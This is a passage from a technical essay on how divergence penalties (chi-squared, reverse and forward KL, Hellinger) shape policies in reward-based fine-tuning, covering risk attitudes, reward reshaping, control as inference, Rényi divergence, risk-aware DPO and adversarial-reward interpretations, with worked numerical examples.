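Response B gains probability under chi-squared and reverse KL but loses it under Hellinger and forward KL, even though its reward of 1 is far above the reference mean. That reward is below the break-even point, which is 1.26 under Hellinger and 2.02 under forward KL. The Hellinger and forward KL policies therefore move probability from both A and B to C.

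When the penalty is weaker, the policies differ in how much probability they give the useless response A. At β = 0.12, chi-squared gives A zero probability, B 0.75 and C 0.25. Reverse KL cannot remove A entirely, but it gives A a probability of about one in 800 million, which is indistinguishable from zero in practice, and puts almost all the rest on C. Hellinger gives A 0.006 and forward KL gives it 0.036.

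*EMA Policy Gradient* helps explain the forward KL result by expanding the penalty, which gives, apart from a constant, β times the average log-probability that the policy assigns to the reference's responses. Maximising that average trains the policy to imitate the reference and is the same objective as supervised fine-tuning on the reference's text. A policy that stopped producing A would imitate the reference very badly, because the reference produces A nine times out of ten.

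The closed form gives a lower bound on the ratios. Under forward KL, λ is the policy's expected reward, so it cannot exceed the highest reward. Every ratio is therefore at least β/(β + R), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. Under reverse KL, the bound is e^(−R/β). As β shrinks, the forward KL bound falls in proportion to β, while the reverse KL bound falls exponentially in 1/β.

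### Comparing penalties fairly

Forward KL is the weakest restraint in the table and chi-squared the strongest, but a second example reverses the order. Brekelmans and colleagues consider two actions with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 and, in some of their cases, a penalty weight of 0.1 in the notation used here. If the reference policy chooses each action with equal probability, they report that the optimal policy with α = 3 always takes the better action, and the formula above gives the same result for chi-squared. Reverse KL takes the better action with probability 0.953 and forward KL with probability 0.860.

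The examples differ in how much a probability can grow. An action that starts at 1/2 can at most double. The penalty function f is slightly larger under chi-squared than under reverse KL for doubling that action's probability (0.5 against 0.39), but half as large for removing the other action (0.5 against 1). Response C starts at 1/100 and can grow a hundredfold, which a large α penalises heavily. With the same β, a divergence can therefore be the weakest penalty on one prompt and the strongest on another.

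Belousov and Peters say that the penalty weight sets the size of a policy update and α sets its direction. This is approximately true for small updates, where all the penalties agree to leading order. In the running example, α also strongly affects the size of the update. At β = 1, the expected reward is 0.286 under chi-squared and 2.015 under forward KL.

A fairer comparison gives each penalty its own weight, chosen so that all the policies reach the same expected reward. Taking 0.630, the value for reverse KL at β = 1, as the target gives:

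| Penalty | β needed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.325 | 0.568 | 0.334 | 0.099 |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 0.669 | 0.182 | 0.149 |
| Hellinger | 1.69 | 0.704 | 0.129 | 0.167 |
| Forward KL | 2.51 | 0.720 | 0.106 | 0.175 |

The probability of C now varies much less across penalties, from 0.099 to 0.175 instead of from 0.039 to 0.657. B gains probability under every penalty. The order of the penalties has reversed for A, the useless response, so forward KL now leaves the most probability on it instead of the least.

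As α falls, probability moves from the middling response to both the best and the worst. Because the mean reward is the same in every row, each row is a mean-preserving spread of the row above it, in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense. With a chi-squared penalty, the policy raises its average reward mainly by producing more decent responses. With a forward KL penalty, it does so by producing more excellent responses, but it also produces more useless ones.

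This pattern holds for any number of responses. In the closed form, a power of the ratio (or its logarithm, for reverse KL) is linear in reward. If we plot the ratio against reward for two members of the α family, the two curves therefore cross at most twice, and the curve with the smaller α is higher at the outer ends. The curves must cross at least twice if the policies differ but have the same total probability and the same mean reward. The policy with the smaller α then gives more probability to the responses with the lowest and highest rewards, and less to those in between.

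Equal expected reward is only one possible basis for comparing the policies. Each policy in the table reaches 0.630 with the smallest possible distance from the reference, as measured by its own divergence. Under reverse KL, the four distances are 0.401, 0.333, 0.343 and 0.356, and the reverse KL policy is the closest at 0.333. The chi-squared policy would be the closest if all four were measured by chi-squared instead.

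Differences in scale can also affect theoretical comparisons. Wu and colleagues study a learner that estimates rewards from preference comparisons, and they bound its policy's cumulative shortfall from the optimum. The bound contains a constant, the largest value of 1/(x f″(x)) over the ratios x that can occur, which measures how strongly an error in the estimated reward changes the log-probability of a response. The constant is 1 for reverse KL and at least 1 for forward KL. It is below 1 for the mixture of reverse KL and chi-squared, and for the mixture of reverse and forward KL, x log x − log x. In simulations with ten actions, both mixtures ended closer to their optimum than reverse KL did.

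However, the mixtures are stronger penalties at the same β. Their curvatures at x = 1 are 3 and 2, against 1 for reverse KL. If we rescale both to a curvature of 1, the constants become the largest values of 3/(1 + 2x) and 2x/(1 + x). Any policy that differs from the reference has some ratios below 1 and some above, so both constants then exceed 1. The mixtures' advantage may therefore come from their strength rather than their shape, and comparing them at equal β cannot separate the two effects. In the running example, setting β = 1/3 gives the chi-squared mixture the same curvature as the other penalties at β = 1. Its policy's probabilities are then 0.779, 0.176 and 0.045, very close to those for plain chi-squared.

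Wang and colleagues steer simulated robots with a controller that samples many possible sequences of actions and weights each according to its cost. They set the cost at which a sequence's weight reaches zero, often by choosing what fraction of the samples to keep, and found this easier than tuning the penalty weight β directly. As α grows, the nonzero weights become equal, which reproduces the cross-entropy method, a standard technique that keeps the best samples and weights them equally. As α approaches 1, with the cut-off adjusted to match, the weights become exponential.

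On five simulated systems, they report lower average costs and less variation in cost than with either exponential weights or the cross-entropy method. The spread pattern predicts less variation than exponential weights when α is above 1. It also predicts the least variation for the cross-entropy method, which has the largest α, and the reported results differ from that. However, the pattern applies only at equal average cost, which their comparison does not hold fixed.

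### Other penalties as reverse KL with a reshaped reward

Reverse KL can reproduce any of these policies if the reward is changed first. With a reward r̃, its optimal ratio is proportional to e^(r̃/β). Setting this equal to the ratio for another member of the family and taking logarithms gives

r̃ = (β/(α − 1)) log(1 + (α − 1)(r − λ)/β),

up to a constant that has no effect on the policy. The slope of r̃ is β/(β + (α − 1)(r − λ)), which is β times the strength of risk-seeking in the dictionary of the previous section. For α above 1 the slope falls as reward rises, so the reshaping is concave and compresses high rewards. For α below 1 it is convex and stretches them. A chi-squared penalty thus acts like a reverse KL penalty on a reward with diminishing returns.

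*EMA Policy Gradient* derives a reshaping between any two f-divergences and proves that the one from forward KL to reverse KL is increasing and convex. In the other direction, forward KL training needs a concave reward of the form c − βZe^(−r/β), where c is a constant, to reproduce a reverse KL policy. The paper also covers the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise between the two KL directions that is outside the α family, and its reshaping is also convex. The paper defines chi-squared as twice the version used here and Hellinger as half, so its formulas for those two divergences need a different β.

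The equivalence applies to policies, not scores. It also requires a reward of minus infinity for any response to which the chi-squared penalty gives zero probability, because under reverse KL every response with a finite reward keeps some probability if the reference can produce it.

Could a developer then apply one fixed curve to all rewards, keep reverse KL and get the effect of another penalty? The obstacle is λ, which depends on the reference probabilities and rewards for each prompt. Suppose that a second prompt has the same three rewards, but the reference produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With β = 1 and the reshaped reward of A set to zero, the other two responses have these reshaped rewards:

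| Penalty | B, first prompt | C, first prompt | B, second prompt | C, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.76 | 1.48 | 1.47 | 2.40 |
| Reverse KL | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Hellinger | 0.73 | 5.06 | 0.61 | 3.15 |
| Forward KL | 0.40 | 5.29 | 0.38 | 3.03 |

Under chi-squared, the gap between A and B is 0.76 on the first prompt and almost twice that on the second. Under forward KL, C's advantage over A shrinks from 5.29 to 3.03 once C is no longer rare. The original rewards are the same on both prompts, but no single function maps them to the reshaped rewards on both. Reverse KL is the exception because λ only adds a constant to its reshaped reward.

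A divergence penalty's effect can be described as a reshaping of the reward, but reshaping the reward doesn't replace the penalty. A fixed concave transformation of the reward would act somewhat like a chi-squared penalty, but it wouldn't adjust to how good the reference policy already is on each prompt. If the reward takes only two values, any increasing transformation just changes the gap between them.

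### Bandits, grid worlds and two meanings of risk

In a 2019 paper, Belousov and Peters tested the α family on small reinforcement-learning problems, years before researchers applied it to language models. In each round, their learner collects data with its current policy, estimates how good each action is, and finds the best policy under the penalty. That policy becomes the reference for the next round, whereas in language-model training the reference usually stays fixed.

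The first test problem was a ten-armed bandit, a choice among ten actions with different average rewards. The averages came from a standard normal distribution, the learner started with equal probabilities, and the penalty weight stayed at 2. With a large positive α, the learner eliminated the worst actions one by one and treated the rest almost equally. With a large negative α, it concentrated on the best action and kept trying the others at equally low rates. With α nearer zero, actions with higher estimated rewards got higher probabilities. Learners with α of 1 or more could take many rounds at the end to decide between the two best actions, while those with α below 1 settled faster.

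The second bandit had twenty arms and noisy rewards. The learner updated its policy every 20 steps, and the penalty weight started at 1 and shrank by a fifth after each update. Belousov and Peters measured regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best arm, and averaged it over 400 runs. Regret was highest when α was very negative or very large. With a very negative α, the learner could settle early on a mediocre arm and take a long time to find the best one, and with a very large α, it could eliminate the best arm by mistake. After roughly 400 steps, values between 0 and 2 performed about as well as UCB, a standard bandit algorithm. As the learner was given more steps, the best α rose from slightly negative values to between 0 and 2.

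Further experiments used three standard tasks with several successive states, Chain, CliffWalking and FrozenLake. Chain had eight states, rewards of 2 and 10, and actions that worked nine times out of ten. Policies trained with negative values of α improved fastest at first, but those with values between 0 and 1 overtook them. Results for α above 1 varied widely between runs, and some runs at α = 10 never reached the best policy. Hellinger beat both KL directions on FrozenLake. Each of these results averages only ten runs, so small differences between neighbouring values of α mean little. The failures at α = 10 are more convincing because the closed form explains them.

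Belousov and Peters base their labels on these experiments, calling α below 0 risk-averse and α above 1 risk-seeking. The utility interpretation appears to give the opposite result, since a small chance of a large reward has the highest utility when α is small.

A bad reward estimate in the running example shows both effects. Suppose that the learner, with β = 1, wrongly estimates C's reward as −1 in the first round, then correctly estimates it as 3 in the second. As in their experiments, each round's policy is the next round's reference. Chi-squared cuts C's probability to zero in the first round, and it stays at zero because each update multiplies the reference probability. Reverse KL lowers C's probability from 0.010 to 0.003 and then raises it to 0.045. Forward KL lowers it to 0.004 and then raises it to 0.62.

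In Belousov and Peters' sense, chi-squared was riskier because it permanently removed C on the basis of one estimate. Forward KL was the lower-risk choice in the first round because it kept C available, but it gave C the most probability in the second. If the reference had stayed fixed, chi-squared would have restored C to 0.039 once the estimate was corrected, so the permanent loss also depends on updating the reference.

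Their label therefore describes how a learner behaves when its estimates may be wrong. They inferred it from which actions survived and how much results varied, without measuring anyone's preferences between gambles. The utility label instead assumes known rewards and describes the value placed on the reward of a random response from the reference, which makes every α risk-seeking.

The two labels are more consistent at low rewards than they sound. Under a chi-squared penalty, risk-seeking grows without limit as the reward falls towards the point where the policy drops a response. A large α therefore gives the more risk-seeking utility for the same responses it might cause the policy to drop.

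## Which uncertainty the risk attitude applies to

The certainty equivalent puts a value on one gamble, the reward of a random response from the reference policy. When a model is in use, its reward is uncertain for other reasons too. Two annotators may score the same answer differently, some prompts are harder than others, and a model that runs code or browses the web depends on events outside its control. The divergence penalty makes the policy risk-seeking about the choice of response and risk-neutral about all other uncertainty.

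### Four kinds of randomness

| Source of randomness | Example | Can training change its probabilities? | Attitude under the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among responses | The reference may produce A, B or C | Yes, at a cost | Risk-seeking |
| Noise in one response's reward | Annotators disagree about an essay | No | Neutral |
| Variation across prompts | Some problems are hard, others easy | No | Neutral |
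| Chance events in an environment | A web page fails to load | No | Neutral |

Suppose that response y earns a random reward whose mean is r̄(y). The objective is then

Σ π(y) r̄(y) − β D_f(π‖π0),

with the sum running over all responses. The noise affects the first term only through its mean, and the second term contains no rewards at all. Noise around the mean therefore changes neither the best policy nor its score, whichever divergence the developer chooses. A spread of rewards across responses, by contrast, does raise the best score.

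In the running example, suppose response C earns 0 or 6 with equal probability instead of a sure 3. Under reverse KL with β = 1, the best score is still 0.297 and the best policy still produces C with probability 0.149. But an algorithm can lose this neutrality if it exponentiates noisy rewards before averaging them. The optimal policy weights each of the reference's responses by e^(r/β), where r must be the mean reward. Weighting each sampled response by the exponential of a single noisy score would give C an average weight of about 202 instead of the correct e³, or about 20. C's probability would rise to 0.64, and the best score would appear to be 1.15.

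Training cannot change which prompts users send, so prompts behave like noise, and differences between them have no value in themselves. Suppose rewards are verifiable and the reference policy solves half of all problems on average. If it solves every problem with probability 1/2, the best average score under reverse KL with β = 1 is 0.620. If it solves half the problems with probability 0.1 and the rest with probability 0.9, the best average score is 0.547. If it always solves half of them and never solves the others, the score is 0.5, and training gains nothing.

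Uncertainty about whether the reward function is right is a separate matter, since no random draw during training resolves it.

### A sure reward against a gamble

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 0 or 1.8 with equal probability. The gamble's mean is 0.9, so a risk-neutral agent prefers the sure reward. The reference policy picks each action half the time, and the penalty is reverse KL with β = 1/2.

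If the penalty applies to the policy alone, the gamble counts as 0.9. The optimal policy weights the two actions by e² and e^1.8 and takes the sure reward with probability 0.55. Other f-divergences would change this probability, but none would favour the gamble, because they would all value it at 0.9.

Now suppose that the calculation treats the action and its outcome together as one "response". It can then shift the probabilities of the outcomes as well, at the usual cost of β per unit of KL divergence. The gamble counts as

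(1/2) log((1 + e^3.6)/2) ≈ 1.47,

and the choice flips. The resulting policy gambles with probability 0.72, because the calculation assumes that the gamble pays 1.8 with probability 0.97. The real probability is still 1/2, so the policy earns 0.928 on average. The untrained reference earns 0.95. The same mistake favours the gamble at any β below about 4, and a larger β makes the imagined shift in the odds too expensive.

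A value of 1.47 would be correct if 0 and 1.8 were the rewards of two responses that the reference produces equally often, because a fine-tuned model could then produce the better one 97 per cent of the time. The value of a spread of rewards therefore depends on whether the policy controls the probabilities of those rewards.

This limits when the closed form for reverse KL is exact. In this example, it gives a best score of 1.286 when applied to whole sequences of actions and outcomes, but the best score any policy can reach is 0.952, so the exponential certainty equivalent is only an upper bound. The gap does not arise when a language model just writes text, because the next state is always the text so far plus the token the model chose, but it can arise once search results, program output or a user's replies enter the sequence.

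### The optimism of control as inference

Researchers in control theory met this mistake in a framework called control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a probability problem. Levine (2018) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Each step an agent takes through a series of states has an extra yes-or-no variable, which marks the step as "optimal" with probability e^r. (Subtracting the highest reward from all rewards keeps this at or below 1.) The method assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions the agent probably took. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a sequence is then proportional to its original probability times the exponential of its total reward. Reverse KL produces the same target when β = 1 and the prior over actions serves as π0.

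The method works when the environment is deterministic. When chance plays a part, good results are evidence about luck as well as about actions. Someone who hears that a gambler came home rich will infer that the gambler placed a bet and also that the bet won. Working backwards from the last step, Levine finds that the value of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[e^V(s′)],

where s′ is the random next state and V(s′) is the value of continuing from it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same rule with a temperature τ, which turns the second term into τ log E[e^(V(s′)/τ)]. Setting τ = 1/2 gives 1.47 for the gamble above.

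Levine warns that one very good outcome can dominate this average even when the likely outcomes are terrible. The rule also gives rare disasters too little weight. Suppose an action yields a reward of 1.2 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01. Its mean reward is 0.188, but with τ = 1/2 the rule values it at 1.195 and prefers it to a sure reward of 1. Levine traces the problem to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence the environment, subject to a penalty for changing the environment's true behaviour. If the agent could do that, it would make sense for it to remove the disaster.

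His remedy is to fix the environment's probabilities at their true values and let only the action probabilities vary. The value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

with an ordinary average over the next state. The exponential average survives in V(s), where it runs over the agent's own actions. The formula is therefore risk-seeking only about what the agent controls.

Current work still has to address this problem. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, list "optimistic inference" as a known difficulty and describe a 2024 correction by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, which adds an entropy term so that inference maximises expected reward. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) describes the same group's more general planning objective, (1/k) log E[e^(kR)], where R is the total reward and k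 sets the attitude to risk, with values near zero making it neutral. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) infers whole policies instead of sequences of events. Its method scores each policy by its expected return, so a lucky sequence does not make a policy look better than it is.

These corrections produce risk neutrality, not caution. If the risky action above yielded 2.1 in the 99 good cases, its mean would be 1.079, and a risk-neutral agent would prefer it to a guaranteed 1 despite the possible loss of 100.

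### Rényi divergence and aversion to chance

A developer who wants caution about chance events has to add it. One method replaces the KL divergence between the agent's behaviour and the target with a Rényi divergence, which for distributions P and Q is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) log E_P[(P/Q)^(α−1)].

For positive α, this is an increasing function of the α-divergence with the same α. Minimising it is therefore the same as minimising chi-squared at α = 2, Hellinger at α = 1/2, and reverse KL in the limit as α approaches 1.

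Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, keep the target from control as inference and allow the agent to change only its action probabilities. They prove that minimising the Rényi divergence of order 1 + η to this target is equivalent to minimising

(1/η) log E[exp(η × (total cost + total log-probability of the actions))].

For small η this is roughly the mean of the bracket plus η/2 times its variance. A positive η therefore penalises variation and a negative η rewards it. To apply the result to the sure reward and the gamble, we divide the rewards by β = 1/2 and reverse their sign to make them costs. Converting back to rewards gives these values:

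| Order 1 + η | η | Value of the gamble | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near −1 | 1.47 | 0.72 |
| 1/2 | −1/2 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 3/2 | 1/2 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Ito and Kashima prove that the policy approaches the optimistic one as the order approaches zero, so Levine's problem case lies at one end of this range. The middle row is Levine's corrected version. At order 2, the action with a reward of either 2.1 or −100 is valued at −97.7, although its mean reward is positive.

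The Rényi divergence here is used to match the target. The penalty is reverse KL in every row, and the target already includes its effect. The two uses of a divergence can produce opposite risk attitudes. A chi-squared penalty makes a model risk-seeking about its own responses, while matching by chi-squared makes an agent risk-averse about chance events.

They also differ in deterministic environments. Ito and Kashima prove that every order gives the same optimal policy there, because the agent can reproduce the target exactly and every divergence is zero at an exact match. By contrast, changing a penalty divergence changes the target, which is why the four penalties in the running example gave four different policies without any chance events.

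Ito and Kashima used their method to train controllers with different values of η on a simulated pendulum of length 1, then ran them without retraining on lengths of 1.25 and 1.5. The controllers performed similarly during training. On the longer pendulums, controllers with larger η lost less performance, and at η = 0.02 the distribution of costs barely changed. The neutral controller developed a second cluster of high-cost runs at length 1.5. These results agree with the theory, but the evidence is limited because the test used one task and one selected controller for each η. Training also failed when η was further than 0.03 from zero, because the exponentials became numerically unstable.

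Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026), in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, extend the theory to systems that move continuously under random disturbances. Their target takes the paths that the system would follow without control and reweights each by e^(−cost/β). (They write λ for β.) The risk-sensitive problem is to minimise (1/θ) log E[e^(θ × total cost)], where a positive θ means risk aversion. Minimising the Rényi divergence of order α to the target solves this problem if

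α = 1 + βθ

and if the noise and the cost of control satisfy a matching condition. For a system with one control input, let the control u push the state at rate gu and cost Ru²/2 per unit of time, and let the noise add variance h² per unit of time. The condition is

h² = βg²/(αR).

The designer therefore cannot choose β freely once the system and the risk attitude are given. With g = R = 1 and h² = 1/2, a neutral attitude requires β = 1/2. Risk aversion of θ = 1 requires β = 1 and α = 2, while mild risk-seeking of θ = −1/2 requires β = 0.4 and α = 0.8. No positive β satisfies the condition if θ is 2 or more. The requirement is stricter for systems with several inputs, because noise and control must act through the same channels, and the control penalty must be smallest in the directions where the noise is strongest.

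The order has a less direct effect here than in Ito and Kashima's setting. Control acts wherever noise does, so it can usually reproduce the target exactly. When it does, the same control minimises the divergence at every order. By the theorem, multiplying this control by α gives the risk-sensitive control, so a risk-averse controller, with α above 1, corrects disturbances more forcefully. The paper proves the equivalence but leaves methods for solving the problem to future work.

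Kataoka and colleagues describe KL control as risk-neutral, whereas the certainty equivalent for reverse KL is that of a risk-seeker. Both descriptions are correct, because the first concerns the random cost of the system under control and the second concerns a random draw from the reference.

### Adding risk-sensitivity to preference training

A simpler method, which is sometimes enough, is to apply a concave function to each measured outcome before the objective averages over noise. With a square root, the sure reward still counts as 1 and the gamble's value drops from 0.9 to 0.67. The function also changes how the model ranks improvements across responses, so this method does not isolate the attitude to noise.

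Researchers who work on language models have mostly addressed other kinds of variation. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the reverse KL solution so that β log(π/π0) replaces the reward, then fits the Bradley–Terry–Luce model to the annotators' choices. A variant called TDPO adds a term for drift at every token. To compute this term, TDPO averages log(π0/π) over next tokens drawn from the reference, which gives the forward KL at that position, and sums the results along the response.

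Risk-aware DPO replaces this average with a risk measure, either conditional value at risk (CVaR, also called Expected Shortfall) or an exponential measure. Suppose the reference gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and training changes them to 0.99 and 0.01. The average of log(π0/π) is only 0.14, but its value for the rarer token is 2.30, which is also the CVaR over the largest tenth. The loss compares the resulting totals for the preferred and rejected responses, alongside the usual DPO comparison.

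The randomness in this method comes from the reference's next-token distribution, and the quantity at risk is drift from the reference. The calculation does not include noisy rewards or an unpredictable environment. The derivation is also weak where it moves a minus sign inside the risk measure. This is valid for an average but generally switches CVaR from one tail to the other. The final loss is therefore better justified as a design choice than as a consequence of the stated objective.

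Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on film reviews, and trained two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, on a dataset of 170,000 dialogues. They measured drift and "reward accuracy", the share of pairs in which the trained policy's implied reward is higher for the preferred response. On the film reviews, their method matched or exceeded TDPO's accuracy with less drift. On the dialogues, they report higher accuracy and less drift in almost all settings. When they repeated one dialogue experiment with three random seeds, accuracy was comparable to TDPO's, and the clearer gains were lower drift and more stable training.

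They also compared answers with those of a GPT-4 model, using a 12-billion-parameter model as the judge:

| Method | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.1 ± 1.9 | 44.7 ± 0.4 |
| TDPO, first version | 51.9 ± 1.8 | 53.0 ± 0.6 |
| TDPO, second version | 52.2 ± 1.6 | 52.2 ± 0.5 |
| Risk-aware DPO, first version | 53.5 ± 1.8 | 53.9 ± 0.5 |
| Risk-aware DPO, second version | 52.1 ± 1.8 | 55.7 ± 0.5 |

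The plain win rates are too close to separate the methods. The second version of Risk-aware DPO has a clear lead once the comparison controls for length, but the judge is questionable, since it preferred small Pythia models to GPT-4 more than half the time. The experiments are stronger evidence that the method reduces drift than that it improves answers, and they include no measure of how bad the worst answers were. Zhang and colleagues caution that the method may not be fully effective against harmful or toxic content.

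Other methods apply a risk measure to the rewards of the responses that the trained policy produces. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a convex exponential utility, which gives more weight to rare successes and keeps the model exploring. Risk-averse RLHF, a 2024 method, instead maximises the average penalised reward of the worst responses to each prompt. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, extend this method to a single model whose user chooses what share of responses counts as the worst. They report results close to those of models trained separately for each share, and that feeding the setting into the model's parameters worked more reliably than stating it in the prompt.

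Their objective takes an ordinary average across prompts, so it is neutral about a model that does well on most prompts and badly on a few. But unlike the divergence penalty, it is not linear in the reward of a single response. If the scores were noisy and the algorithm ranked them without averaging first, it would treat a response with an unlucky score as a bad response, and the model would learn to avoid responses with unpredictable scores.

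## The same penalty read as caution about the reward function

Several papers describe the divergence penalty as protection against a mistaken reward function. This cautious reading follows from the same objective as the risk-seeking one, although the two sound like opposites. It comes from fixing the policy and letting an imagined opponent choose the reward, whereas the certainty equivalent came from choosing the best policy for a given reward.

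### An opponent who edits the rewards

The conjugate of f* is f, so f(x) is the largest value of xy − f*(y) over all y. Setting y = Δr/β for each response and averaging over the reference gives a second expression for the penalty:

β D_f(π‖π0) = max over Δr of E_π[Δr] − β E_π0[f*(Δr/β)].

Subtracting this from the expected reward turns the maximum into a minimum:

E_π[r] − β D_f(π‖π0) = min over Δr of E_π[r − Δr] + β E_π0[f*(Δr/β)].

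The right-hand side describes a game. The developer picks a policy, and an opponent who has seen the policy subtracts an amount Δr(y) from the reward of each response. A negative Δr(y) raises the reward. The opponent wants to lower the policy's average reward, but the last term counts against the opponent.

For reverse KL the payment is β(E_π0[exp(Δr/β)] − 1), which grows exponentially with the amount subtracted. Suppose the opponent increases every Δr by the same tiny amount. The policy's reward falls by that amount, and the payment rises by that amount times E_π0[exp(Δr/β)]. At the opponent's best choice the two balance, so the average is exactly 1 and the payment is zero. We can therefore drop the payment and simply limit the opponent to subtractions that satisfy

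E_π0[exp(Δr/β)] ≤ 1.

The most damaging choice in this set is Δr = β log(π/π0). It subtracts the most reward from the responses whose probability training has raised by the largest factor, and its average under the policy is the KL penalty.

*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) first described this opponent, for a single decision and a KL penalty. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extended the argument to tasks with many states and to any objective that is concave in how often the agent visits each state and action. Brekelmans and colleagues then worked out the opponent's set for the α family. The first and third of these papers write the penalty weight as 1/β, so their worst case is (1/β) log(π/π0), while Husain and colleagues write the weight as ε. Ortega and Lee also scale the opponent's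 payment differently, which adds a constant to every subtraction, equal to β log β in the notation used here. This constant doesn't affect the policy and is zero at β = 1.

In the running example with reverse KL and β = 1, the opponent's best reply to the optimal policy is:

| Response | Probability after training | Reward r | Subtraction Δr | Reward left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.669 | 0 | −0.297 | 0.297 |
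| B | 0.182 | 1 | 0.703 | 0.297 |
| C | 0.149 | 3 | 2.703 | 0.297 |

The opponent raises the reward of the useless response and cuts the other two until all three are worth 0.297, the certainty equivalent found earlier. A policy that always gave C would do much worse, because the opponent could cut C's reward by 4.61, leaving −1.61. Against the unchanged reference, no permitted subtraction lowers the average reward, which stays at 0.12.

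Ortega and Lee prove that, under reverse KL, the rewards left after the opponent's cuts are always equal at the optimum. This is a property of Nash equilibrium, in which a player who randomises must be indifferent among the options in the mix. If C were still worth more than A, the developer would shift probability to C, and the opponent would respond by cutting C further.

Husain and colleagues prove that the penalised optimum is also an optimal policy, with no penalty, for the worst-case reward. This is one of the best-known results in this literature, but we learn little about the policy from it, because every policy is optimal for that reward. In the example, the worst-case reward is 0.297 for every response. In their setting with several states, the worst-case reward of an action has the form V(s) − γE[V(s′)], where V(s) is the value of the current state, s′ is the next state and γ discounts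 the future. Adding the discounted expected value of the next state gives V(s) whatever the action. However, the penalised optimum guarantees more reward across the whole set of reward functions than any other policy does.

The developer may not be indifferent between all the responses if the policy drops one of them. With the chi-squared penalty and β = 0.1, the best policy gives A no probability, and the formula of Brekelmans and colleagues gives B and C a reward of 0.93 but A only 0.73. The opponent has no reason to raise A's reward further, because 0.73 is already too low for the developer to switch back to A.

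### How much the opponent can take

For any f-divergence, the opponent may subtract Δr from the reward exactly when no policy could score above zero with Δr as its reward, under the same reference and penalty. The opponent can therefore always subtract r − V, where V is the best score for the real reward, because lowering every reward by V lowers the best score to zero. This leaves every response with the reward V, which explains the indifference.

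The most the opponent can take from a single response, by raising the others as far as necessary, equals the penalty on a policy that always gives that response. For β = 1 in the running example the limits are:

| Penalty | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.056 | 5.06 | 49.5 |
| Reverse KL | 0.105 | 2.41 | 4.61 |
| Hellinger | 0.205 | 2.80 | 3.60 |
| Forward KL | No limit | No limit | No limit |

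Under a chi-squared penalty, the opponent can cut the reward of the rare response C heavily but that of the common response A only slightly. The difference is smaller under Hellinger. Forward KL sets no limit on the cuts because a policy that gives any response zero probability incurs an infinite penalty, but the opponent has to raise the other rewards enormously to make very large cuts.

Brekelmans and colleagues plotted these sets for two actions and found that the set is wider for α = −1 than for reverse KL, and narrower for α = 3. If both actions start at probability 1/2, the opponent can lower one action's reward by at most 0.5β for α = 3 and 0.69β for reverse KL, and without limit for α = −1. With C at 1/100, the opponent can lower its reward more under the large-α penalties than under reverse KL. So whether one divergence is more robust than another depends on the reference probabilities.

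Doubling β doubles every subtraction the opponent can make, so a stronger penalty protects against larger reductions in reward. Eysenbach and Levine had reached the opposite conclusion in 2021 by studying an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability. This bonus gives the same optimal policy as a KL penalty towards a uniform reference, but it adds a constant to the score. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the constant causes the disagreement, which disappears when the divergence is used instead. With the constant, the opponent's set excludes even the unmodified reward, and the worst case raises every reward.

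Agents were also trained on a small grid where a pill gave a reward of 5 and each step into water gave −1. Next to the goal, the opponent cut the reward for moving towards the goal and raised the reward for moving towards the water. With a weak penalty, these changes were small and the agent acted almost deterministically. A stronger penalty made the changes larger and lowered the agent's penalised score. The experiment illustrates the theory's predictions, but it did not test the agents on rewards that someone had specified wrongly by accident.

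### Pessimism about probabilities

Decision theorists tell a similar story about a malicious nature, but theirs concerns doubtful probabilities. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) describes Daniel Ellsberg's example of two urns, each with 100 green and red balls. One holds 50 of each colour and the other an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability for green in the second urn can explain this, since a person who thought green unlikely there should prefer to bet on red from that urn. Economists call this preference for known probabilities ambiguity aversion.

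Formally, ambiguity aversion is a preference for hedging. Someone may be indifferent between betting on green and betting on red from the unknown urn. Holding half of each bet guarantees half the prize, and an ambiguity-averse person likes this at least as much as either bet alone. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler modelled such a person as holding a set of possible distributions and judging each option by the distribution that is worst for it.

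Variational preferences, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006, replace the set with a cost. The person values an uncertain payoff u at

min over p of E_p[u] + c(p),

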